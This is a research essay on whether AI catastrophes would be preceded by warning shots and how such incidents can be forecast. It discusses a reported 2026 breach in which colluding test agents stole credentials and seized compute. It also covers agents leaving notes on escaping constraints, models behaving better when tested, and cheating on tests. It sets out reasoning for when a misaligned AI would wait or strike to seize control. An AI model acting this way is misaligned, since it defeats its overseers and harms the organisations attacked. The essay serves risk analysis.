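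The breach is strong evidence that current training can produce agents that knowingly break limits to get a better score and recruit each other to do it. It is weaker evidence that such agents will seek lasting control. METR reports no plans to outlast the test and no sustained effort to deceive OpenAI's staff, either of which would have been much more probable in a dangerous world. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems defensible, which would raise the probability for the analyst in the example from 5% to between 10 and 14%. Someone who puts more weight on the events of 19 July could reasonably go higher.

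### Which events would change people's minds

The best attempt to measure how people would change their views took place three years before the breach. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about risks to humanity. It followed up with a structured debate about AI in April and May 2023.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The concerned group, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records of accurate prediction, gave 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would have an answer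 by 2030 that would change their forecasts as much as possible.

One of the best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate on its own and avoid being shut down. If the answer was yes, the sceptics expected to raise their probability of a catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. They would still think one very unlikely, but the increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 10.

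The sceptics expected to learn much less from a series of escalating incidents that ended with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. Those incidents would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to 0.25%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. It seems odd that a laboratory finding would change their estimate more than a disaster. Perhaps they thought that governments would respond to a disaster and so reduce the remaining risk. In that case, the figure combines the disaster's evidence about AI with the effect of the response, and a proper likelihood ratio should include only the evidence.

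Members of the concerned group said they would worry less if years went by without anyone finding these abilities, because they expected dangerous abilities to appear as models improved. Their other most important questions tended to concern alignment research, whereas the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power. The same event would therefore often change one group's views but not the other's.

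Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close about 5% of the gap by 2030, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Most of the disagreement came from deeper views about how the world works, and near-term events provide only slight evidence about those views.

The study is small, and its forecasts date from 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4. The institute released its report in March 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) is a peer-reviewed version. The Hugging Face breach comes closer to meeting the condition on replication and shutdown than anything that existed in 2023, since agents acquired credentials and computing power that nobody had given them. But agents that volunteer for permadeath are not avoiding shutdown, so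 a sceptic from 2023 could fairly say that the condition has not been met.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Their records on short-term questions therefore give little reason to prefer either group's starting estimate, and the choice matters a great deal when one estimate is more than a hundred times higher than the other.

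### How nuclear engineers analyse precursors

In nuclear power, engineers can often calculate how close an event came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. For each notable event at a power plant, its analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given that the event happened.

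The analysts start from a model of the plant that lists the ways an accident could unfold. They mark the equipment that failed in the event as failed and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. Then they add up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage. The commission generally treats an event as a precursor if the total is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

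Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the operators have to restore power before the batteries run out, which they fail to do one time in ten. The probability of core damage is therefore 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 25,000. The storm is a precursor even though both generators start and nobody is hurt.

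If one generator had already been out for repairs, the probability would be 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500, and the same uneventful storm would count as a significant precursor. In a real case in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission estimated that the damage had added about six in a thousand to the probability of a core accident.

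This method gets information from accidents that did not happen. Analysts can add up the probabilities from all plants over a year to estimate roughly how many core accidents to expect, even if there were none. The method does not depend on how frightened anybody was, but it needs a list of accident paths and reasonable failure rates for each step.

### What Heinrich's ratio leaves out

A cruder approach is to estimate the number of serious accidents from the number of small ones, using a fixed ratio. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. According to him, for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. People often draw this as a pyramid and conclude that reducing the accidents at the base will also reduce the major injuries at the top.

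Critics such as Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, have pointed out that Heinrich's original records are unavailable, so nobody can check how he got his figures. A more serious objection is that small and large accidents often have different causes. A refinery can prevent hundreds of slips and cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and a later inquiry found that the company had mistaken its low rate of personal injuries for a sign that the plant itself was safe.

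Heinrich's ratio was about accidents of the same kind, a restriction that people often leave out when they cite the pyramid. The roughly 30 cases that AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026 are of different kinds. They include a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents and a model that filled in visa forms on the wrong website. A drop in form-filling mistakes would be little evidence of whether agents will cooperate against their developer.

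### Why these methods may fail for AI

First, there is no agreed path to the accident, though Cotra sketches one. Agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, compromise the systems that should detect it, draw in newer models, gain control of the company's AI development, and seize hard power once governments and armies depend on its AI systems. An analyst could multiply the probabilities of these five steps, as in the example of the storm. If each step has a 50% probability given the one before, the whole path has a probability of about 3%. At 20% per step, the figure is about 0.03%. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, which differ by a factor of almost 100.

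Cotra's remark that the breach was more than halfway to a takeover therefore compares the breach with earlier cheating. It doesn't give the probability of a takeover given the breach, which depends on the obstacles that remain. Christiano says there is no quantitative model or reference class for an AI takeover, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives one such number, a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development.

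AI systems also change too quickly for anyone to build up a long record of how often they fail. An engineer can learn about a diesel generator from decades of tests on similar machines. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack, and METR could not run it even during the investigation. A failure rate measured on that model might not apply to its successor, which will have different training and tools.

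Wei and Heim add that incident investigation is still immature in AI, and that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. There is no similar estimate of the share of AI incidents that becomes public, so a rise in the number of publicly known incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse, that there are more agents, or that companies have started looking for incidents.

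Common causes of failure create another difficulty. In the storm example, the two generators were supposed to fail independently. If contaminated fuel also disables both one time in 500, the probability of core damage rises about sixfold, to roughly one in 4,200. Nuclear analysts therefore model common causes explicitly. AI agents have many common causes of failure, because thousands of them can be copies of one model and use the same software. Their safeguards can also share weaknesses, especially if a developer uses one copy of a model to watch another.

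Incidents cannot simply be added together as evidence, because they may share a cause. Suppose each of 30 incidents has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.2 to the power of 30, or about 237, and an analyst who began at 5% would end up at 93%. If all 30 happened because the companies used the same flawed training method, she would learn most of what there was to learn from the first few, and her probability might stay below 10%. Similarly, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face provide much less evidence than 700 independent cases would, because nearly all were copies of one model and they shared a message board.

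### Near misses that leave somebody to count them

The record has a further gap for dangers that could kill everyone. Historians can count the times nuclear war nearly began, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, only because no nuclear war has wiped them out. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap an "anthropic shadow", the part of history that observers cannot see because the events in it would have left no observers. They applied the idea to several extinction risks, including asteroid impacts.

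To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 worlds each go through one nuclear crisis. The crisis becomes a war in 300 of them, and the war kills everyone in 200 of those. Historians then exist in 800 worlds, 100 of which have had a war. If the historians could pool their records, they would find that one crisis in eight had led to war, when the true figure was three in ten. If no war left survivors, they would find no wars, whatever the true figure was.

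Survivors can count crises, false alarms and broken safeguards, which show how often the world comes close to catastrophe. But their own history cannot show how often a crisis ends in a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no one would be left to observe it. A long record of near misses without such a catastrophe could therefore mean that the last safeguard is robust, or that it is weak and happened to hold. Finding out which requires analysing the safeguard itself.

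Philosophers disagree about whether survival is nevertheless some evidence of safety. John Leslie imagines a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but it still seems reasonable for him to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our survival through eighty years of nuclear weapons may be some evidence of safety.

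Survival so far is only weak evidence of safety, even if it counts in full. If the yearly risk of a war that killed everyone were 1%, humanity would have had about a 45% chance of surviving for eighty years. Survival would be only about 2.2 times as likely in a world with no such risk. Capable AI agents have been around for a much shorter time. Even if they had carried a 10% risk of catastrophe in each of the past three years, there would have been a 73% chance of avoiding one. The absence of a catastrophe among the incidents so far therefore favours safety by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.4.

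## Whether dangerous AI would give warnings before a catastrophe

Many people who would delay strict rules on AI expect smaller failures to come first, early enough for someone to prevent a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) quotes a version of this view from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. Garfinkel said in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and that they presumably wouldn't go on building systems that kept failing badly.

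This expectation depends on five premises:

1. Developers build weaker systems before they build any that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Some of the weaker systems have the same faults as the dangerous ones.
3. Some of them act on those faults before they are able to succeed.
4. People see the failures and understand them.
5. Enough time remains to do something about it.

The premises are about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Biological attacks, cyberattacks and a slow loss of human influence would follow different patterns.

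### Why weaker systems should fail first

Carlsmith starts from a fairly hopeful position. Weaker systems are easier to correct. They are also more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them, because it takes strategic ability to foresee getting caught. He compares their first deceptions to the lies of small children, which adults easily spot. Researchers would also put AI agents in contained environments and try to provoke them into misbehaving. If early agents lied, escaped or took computing power without permission, people would learn that the training methods behind them were unreliable.

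In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a long online debate that began in 2020, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compared AI with humans. Everyone knows that some people deceive others, because plenty of them get caught rather than waiting until they can take over the world. Shah expected the same of AI unless its abilities jumped suddenly from harmless to overwhelming. His example was an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over all the company's money.

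Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the chief executive would retaliate or shut the AI down. A sensible AI would try this only if it could achieve its goal quickly or get out of reach, perhaps by using the money to build a copy of itself in North Korea. That is a fair point about a patient AI, but some humans embezzle even though they risk prison.

### Why a capable system might wait

Suppose an AI wants control of the company that runs it, and a failed attempt would end its chances for good. If it acts now, it has a 5% chance of success (all numbers here are invented). If it plans to wait a year, there is a 50% chance that the company will replace it first, but if it is still running, it will have a 60% chance of success. Waiting therefore gives it a 30% chance overall (0.5 × 0.6), which is better than acting now.

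If the company is 95% likely to replace the AI within the year, waiting gives the AI only a 3% chance of success (a 5% chance of not being replaced times a 60% chance of succeeding later). It would then do better to act at once, even though it would probably fail, and a failed attempt would be a warning shot.

Carlsmith expects fewer warnings as AI systems get better at strategy, whether or not developers have fixed the underlying problem. A more capable system can better predict what people are looking for and which misbehaviour they will detect. People might take the lack of warnings as proof that they had solved the problem, or decide that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence. The period of open misbehaviour might be very short, or never happen, because an AI that knows enough about the world to see why money and computing power are useful may also know enough to foresee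 the consequences of getting caught taking them.

Kokotajlo made a similar argument by separating three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. Even if all three improve gradually, an AI that becomes good at deception and at judging its chances before it is able to take over is likely to succeed on its first attempt. He compared this to a mutiny, where the captain may see no small rebellions beforehand because the sailors keep quiet until enough of them are ready.

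Training can also hide a fault. Carlsmith points out that if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the penalties give it information about which lies those are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares a misbehaving AI model to a faulty car, which the manufacturer can recall. But a recall depends on someone noticing the defect, and a smarter model could hide its own by pretending to share its developers' aims during training and afterwards, in order to gain power later.

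All these arguments for waiting apply only to an AI with long-term goals, since an AI whose only goal is to pass today's test gains nothing by waiting.

### Uniform and varied systems

In the invented example, the AI acts early because its replacement might want something else. Suppose instead that any replacement has an 80% chance of sharing its goals. The chance that a system with those goals is still running in a year is then 5% + (95% × 80%), or 81%. Waiting has about a 49% chance of success (0.81 × 0.6), so the AI should wait even though the company will almost certainly replace it.

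Evan Hubinger, whose post started the 2020 debate, thought that advanced AI systems would be uniform in this way. Training one costs far more than running it, so its owner would run many copies and other organisations would pay to use them. Competitors who built their own would follow a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Each generation would also help build the next, and could pass on its faults.

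If all the AI systems were deceptive, none would need to strike early to preempt a rival, and they could wait for the best moment to act together. Hubinger expected that, by default, there would be no warning shot for deception.

Shah doubted that AI systems built with the same methods would have the same faults. Companies train their systems further for different tasks, which could change how they behave, and he saw no reason why systems with unintended goals should all have the same ones. He also thought that most kinds of warning could occur even if the systems were alike. For example, an AI might bungle a deceptive plan, or a researcher might prove that it was deceptive. Kokotajlo agreed with Hubinger that warnings could fail to appear even if there was no sudden jump in ability.

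Commenters drew analogies from history. Rival air forces in the Second World War flew fairly similar fighter planes, perhaps because armies soon retire inferior designs. But the Manhattan Project developed two different kinds of atomic bomb because its scientists were not sure which would work better.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning. Shah included anything that could create consensus among experts, and mentioned as a minor case an AI in a boat-racing game that learned to circle collecting points instead of finishing the race. Hubinger wanted a system in use that caused obvious harm, and Kokotajlo had been thinking of deaths or losses of millions of dollars. They were much closer on the most dramatic kind of warning, in which an AI tries to take over the world and fails. Shah gave this only a 20% chance, even assuming gradual progress and an unsolved problem.

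The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 gives some support to both sides. Most of the attacking agents were copies of one model, and they organised themselves within hours, much as Hubinger would expect. But copies of a second model joined in, so agents did not need to be identical to cooperate. Copies of the same model also varied, since a few refused or held back. Their similarity did not keep the attack hidden either. Near-identical systems may all fail openly if they share a fault that makes them reckless, or all behave well until they misbehave together if the fault leads them to wait. Uniformity matters mainly because it reduces the chance that one unusual system will misbehave early and alert people to the rest.

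### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer "maybe" to the question in their title, *Will there be warning shots?* The page supplements their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting frontier AI development. They do not expect a warning from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people switch it off.

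A disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a terrorist gets around an AI model's safeguards and uses it to help make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the damage an AI does grows in proportion to how dangerous it is. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI could therefore become much more capable while its visible failures still looked minor, and each new escape attempt would seem familiar.

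Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the Apollo programme. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and knew that the cabin's pure oxygen had made it worse. NASA then changed its methods, and six of its next seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot trace a failure in this way and so retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

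Weaker systems could still give useful warnings even if their point about superintelligence is right, and they don't claim otherwise. The July breach suggests that people can learn more about a stronger system from a weaker one's failure than the comparison with Apollo implies. Outside researchers worked out much of what the agents were trying to do, but not how training had produced those aims, which an engineer would need to know to fix the fault.

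### Jagged abilities and gradual progress

In 2026 some AI safety writers replied that the older view, that everything will seem fine until it is too late, fits current AI poorly. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model with unusual goals may not last long enough to carry out a patient plan. It might make a clumsy attempt while it still can, like the AI in the example that expects a replacement with different goals.

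AI abilities are also jagged, meaning a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find no harder. An AI that is an expert hacker might still misjudge its chances of success or overlook a safeguard. If progress is slow or sometimes stalls, there will also be more time for partly capable systems to make mistakes.

These are good reasons to think warnings are more likely than Hubinger did, at least from systems that are bad at judging their own chances. But jaggedness could also make warnings less likely, because a jagged system might become good at deception and self-assessment before it can take over, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. Frequent replacement encourages early attempts only if successors have different goals, so its effect depends on the question that Hubinger and Shah left unsettled.

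### The premises and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Weaker AI systems come before stronger ones, and so far their failures have tended to grow in scale. About a month before the July breach, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its tests more than any other model it had measured. But the increases in scale have been large, since only six months before the breach, most known cases involved a single agent cheating.

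It is less certain that weaker systems share the faults of dangerous ones. Astral Codex Ten attributes the breach to training on tasks such as coding and hacking, which it thinks gives AI models goals at several levels. These would be to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that helped before, and to gain capabilities that make the model more successful in general. If so, stronger models with similar training should have the same fault, and a general goal of gaining capabilities is close to a goal of gaining power.

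In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport attributes the agents' behaviour to just unpredictability. He notes that the creators of ExploitGym, the hacking test, often saw agents break in through a different flaw from the one in their instructions, even though using the suggested flaw is almost always the right choice. If he is right, the problem might shrink as models become more reliable. But many of the July agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, which suggests a fault in their goals more than unpredictability. This supports the premise for AIs that recklessly pursue a score, but not for AIs that try to gain lasting control.

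The incidents most strongly support the premise that some systems act before they can succeed. The July agents took over servers and stole credentials without finding a general way to fool the scorer. But these agents were incautious, and their failures do not show that cautious systems would also fail visibly. Similarly, a bank that catches ten clerks stealing cash learns that some clerks steal, but it learns very little about whether another clerk has been falsifying the accounts for years.

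In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and tend to behave better when they believe they are. This need not involve a hidden plan, since a model may simply have learned to behave well in test-like situations. But it makes good test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Strategic concealment also requires the ability to tell when somebody is watching, and models have this ability while they are still poor at many of the other skills concealment requires.

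Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators rather than an automatic scorer. She also thinks later groups of agents could hide the evidence of their actions better, and companies could hide the problem without fixing it, so she is unsure whether another warning as clear as this one will come before it is too late.

The public is less likely to learn of failures inside AI companies' own systems, because companies are under less pressure to disclose them than incidents that harm somebody else. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, used this to explain why the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS also quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and cites a Reuters report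 that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints.

Investigators also increasingly need AI to read the records, and what it reads may influence it. In a passage quoted by Platformer, METR warns that reading the July transcripts could have made the idea of colluding with other agents more prominent to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it relied on. The premise that people will see failures therefore holds for obvious ones that reach outsiders, but is doubtful for the rest.

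### How much time a warning would leave

A warning is useful only if it comes while catastrophe can still be prevented. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* mentions a researcher who said they would change their position if an AI took control of a data centre, and comments that this would probably be too late. It would not necessarily be too late, because people might regain control. On 19 July 2026, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company stopped them the same day. It probably would be too late if the AI could keep the data centre despite everyone who wanted it back.

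Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be capable of a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company, the first step on the path to AI takeover she describes. If the next jump does take six months, detection alone could use up more than a third of that time if it took as long as the 68 days between the OpenAI agents' first note and the July alert.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, had already exposed this weakness in April and June 2025, in exercises that simulated a loss of control at a frontier AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Even if OpenAI responds well to its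 own warning, other developers would also have to respond.

Carlsmith accepts that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product. But some developers might carry on after a clear warning because they rate the risk lower than others do or want the profits, and their progress would put pressure on more cautious developers. He compares this to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

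Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful precedent. *Warning shots*, a post from August 2026, points out that governments seem to have grasped the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. If leaders can understand a danger in advance, they don't have to wait for an accident before acting. The July breach and its aftermath support the premise that there will be enough time to act, but only in the narrow sense that people could contain the first large failure.

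### Biological weapons

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that misuse can begin with a system that follows its instructions accurately. For example, a person could use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon. Years of good behavior by AI agents would therefore give no reassurance about this danger, and the escapes of July 2026 are not a direct warning of it.

Failed attacks can serve as warnings, but people may not recognise them. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. The cult had used a harmless vaccine strain, and neighbours complained only of the smell. Nobody at the time identified the spraying as a biological attack, although it was a near miss for mass murder. Two years later the cult killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent.

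Even a successful attack might not serve as a warning about AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19 or of the 1918 influenza pandemic. To show that AI had helped, investigators would probably need the attacker's conversations with a model. AI companies may keep these only if their safety systems flagged them as dangerous, and a system that failed to block the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversations. The attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, or run an open model on a private computer, which would leave no record with any company.

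The first successful attack could also be the catastrophe itself, or could leave governments too busy with the sick to deal with AI. Laboratory studies of how much models help with dangerous work are therefore likely to give better warning than waiting for an attack, because they can detect the ability before anyone uses it.

### Cyberattacks

Attacks on computer systems vary widely in severity, so smaller ones are very likely to precede a disastrous one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists several that involved no AI agents. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, which shut down its pipeline and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. AI agents have since been involved in other intrusions, including a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026.

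People may get used to so many attacks, since each is only a little worse than the one before. Technical damage is also a poor guide to how much attention an attack gets. The Colonial Pipeline attack did not reach the pipeline's controls, but Americans remember the queues for petrol. The more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's grid left little impression outside the security community.

Small attacks may also be a poor guide to the largest ones. If an attack disables one power company, engineers can restore service with help from neighbouring companies. If AI let an attacker disable hundreds of companies at once, the neighbours could not help, and records of separate attacks would not show how long recovery would take.

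### Slow loss of influence

People could also lose control of their affairs without any attack or escape. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how organisations may erode human oversight by handing more decisions to AI as it becomes faster and cheaper than people. It quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who asks what happens to warfare when generals must defer to AI or give the enemy a decisive advantage. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, and the AI systems could be doing what their users asked.

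Something like the early part of this process is already happening in the US military. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, development of the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse sensor data, began in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Image-recognition models made targeting about ten times faster, and language models then made it five times faster again. Operators who were sceptical at first reportedly became less so as they used it. This large change happened without any single event that would have made the public stop and think, although nobody has lost control of the military to AI.

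Researchers often call the general danger "gradual disempowerment". Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, objects that the term lumps together several scenarios, only some of which make sense to him. These scenarios would have different warning signs. If the worry is that officers approve whatever targets an AI suggests, one sign would be how often they reject one. If the worry is that companies can no longer run without AI, a better sign would be how long they could operate with it switched off. In both cases the warning would be a trend, which people would see only if somebody had started measuring early.

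## How far warning shots can be forecast

Forecasting an AI warning shot can mean predicting whether a class of event will happen at all, how often it will happen, which event will come next and when, or whether anyone will treat it as a warning. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

Parkfield, California, a small town on the San Andreas fault, had six moderate earthquakes between 1857 and 1985, on average about 22 years apart. In 1985 seismologists predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993, but it came in 2004. They were right about the kind of event and roughly right about its frequency, but missed the date by more than a decade.

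### What a good forecast looks like

"An AI agent will break into another organisation's systems during a test before 2028" is a forecast about a class of event. It needs a probability and a definition strict enough that two strangers would agree on whether it came true. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Forecasters average many scores because a single one means little.

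A forecaster predicting how often something will happen should give a range, such as two to nine break-ins next quarter with 90% confidence, and state how many test runs they are assuming. Over many such forecasts, about nine in ten of the true counts should fall inside the ranges. Among forecasters who pass that check, the one with the narrowest ranges is the most useful.

Forecasters predicting a particular event have to spread their probability over possible months, companies and methods, and their score depends on how much they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave July 2026 a 6% chance put three times as much probability on the correct month as one who gave every month 2%, but neither forecast would have helped Hugging Face's security staff decide when to work extra hours.

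Forecasts about the reaction to a warning shot are conditional. For example, a forecaster might predict that if a test agent breaks into another company, at least two named developers will suspend such tests within 30 days. Nobody can score this forecast unless a break-in happens, so forecasters build a track record on such questions slowly.

### Estimating a rate from three incidents

After OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. IST reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems, the earliest in April. Suppose, for illustration, that these were the only such incidents in the four months from April to July, and that incidents happen independently at a steady average rate.

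Three incidents in four months is an average of 2.25 per quarter. Under these assumptions, the number of incidents per quarter follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. The probability of no incidents is then e^−m, where m is the average. For m = 2.25, this is about 11%, so the chance of at least one incident in the next quarter is about 89%.

Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true average could have been as low as 0.62 incidents per four months, where three or more would occur by chance one time in 40, or as high as 8.8, where three or fewer would occur one time in 40. These limits form the usual 95% confidence interval. Per quarter, they are 0.46 and 6.6, which puts the chance of at least one incident anywhere between 37% and more than 99%. A quarter with no incidents and a quarter with ten would both be consistent with the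 record.

Starting the count in April also inflates the estimate, because the first known incident happened that month. If Anthropic had been running similar tests since January, with no incidents before April, the average would fall to about 1.3 per quarter.

A longer record would narrow the range. With 30 independent incidents, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 20 to 43. The 30 or so cases that AI developers have disclosed cannot be used for this calculation because many were not independent.

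### What breaks the estimate

Companies keep running more agents. An analyst can partly allow for this by counting incidents per run, which for Anthropic's search gives about two per 100,000. Twice as many runs should then produce twice as many incidents if the agents stay the same, but the agents change. According to IST, OpenAI said that earlier models had come up against the same weakness in its sandbox and given up. An analyst relying on those models' record would have forecast a rate near zero until a later model kept trying.

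Better safeguards, by contrast, lower the rate of incidents. In all the incidents IST examined, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. If developers reliably closed that route, the rate could fall sharply within weeks, and a forecast based on the summer of 2026 would be much too high. Willison (2026) quotes an October news report in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training if models reach the internet in unauthorised ways.

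Shared causes are a bigger problem for the calculation. Anthropic's three incidents all took place in an outside evaluation partner's test environment, where a misconfiguration had left internet access on. If we count them as one failure, the estimate falls to 0.75 per quarter and the chance of at least one more in the next quarter falls to 53%. The interval for that chance runs from 2% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful.

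The analyst also has to choose whether to count incidents, runs or actions. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 runs, but IST counts 17 separate actions, 15 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

Finally, incidents tend to become public when somebody looks for them, so a statistical model fitted to disclosure dates would partly forecast disclosures rather than incidents. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement. A chart by date of disclosure would therefore show nothing from Anthropic in the spring and a cluster at the end of July, although at least one of the incidents was months old. Willison noted on 7 October that edits to a Wikipedia test site, which he lists among accidental cyberattacks, seem to have begun on 12 May. Recorded dates can also be wrong, even for the best-known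 case, the Hugging Face break-in. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, dates the break-in to 22 July, which is more than a week late and the day after OpenAI's announcement.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic publishes more detail. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, and staff chose them as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating.

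### Who predicted the July break-in

Several people had described this kind of event before it happened. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters* (Chan, 2026) cites a July 2022 prediction by Ajeya Cotra that models might seek rewards through "operational and computer security vulnerabilities" instead of official channels. It also quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote in their 2025 book that a model able to run its own code could probably break out of the container running it.

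By the spring of 2026 the warnings were more specific. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", though not one that could survive serious efforts to remove it. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to remove in the coming months. This was a good forecast of the general trend. Within about two months of the report's publication in May, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were organising themselves on a hidden message board.

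In February 2026, IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* listed "unauthorized resource acquisition" as one of seven behaviours to watch for. In May, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) called loss of control a legitimate near-term concern.

These statements deserve some credit, but less than they might seem to. None of them gave a probability for a break-in by test agents, so they can't be scored. Some also described things that had already happened on a smaller scale. IST said that all seven behaviours it described had already appeared in experiments, research or deployed products. Chan notes that METR's catalogue included an OpenAI model that tried to hack METR's own infrastructure. Cotra had predicted this kind of event four years ahead but was still surprised by the attack.

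### How the forecasting questions turned out

Forecasting sites offer a stricter test because they record probabilities in advance. Metaculus combines its users' predictions, and Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly bet play money.

Forecasters were confident that some break-in by an AI system would be reported. In October 2024 Metaculus showed a 95% chance that someone would report an AI system independently gaining unauthorised access to another computer before 2033. The same question on Manifold, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, stood at 88% in April 2025. If the July break-in counts, as it surely should, these forecasts score about 0.003 and 0.014, which is excellent, but a deadline eight years away made them easy to get right.

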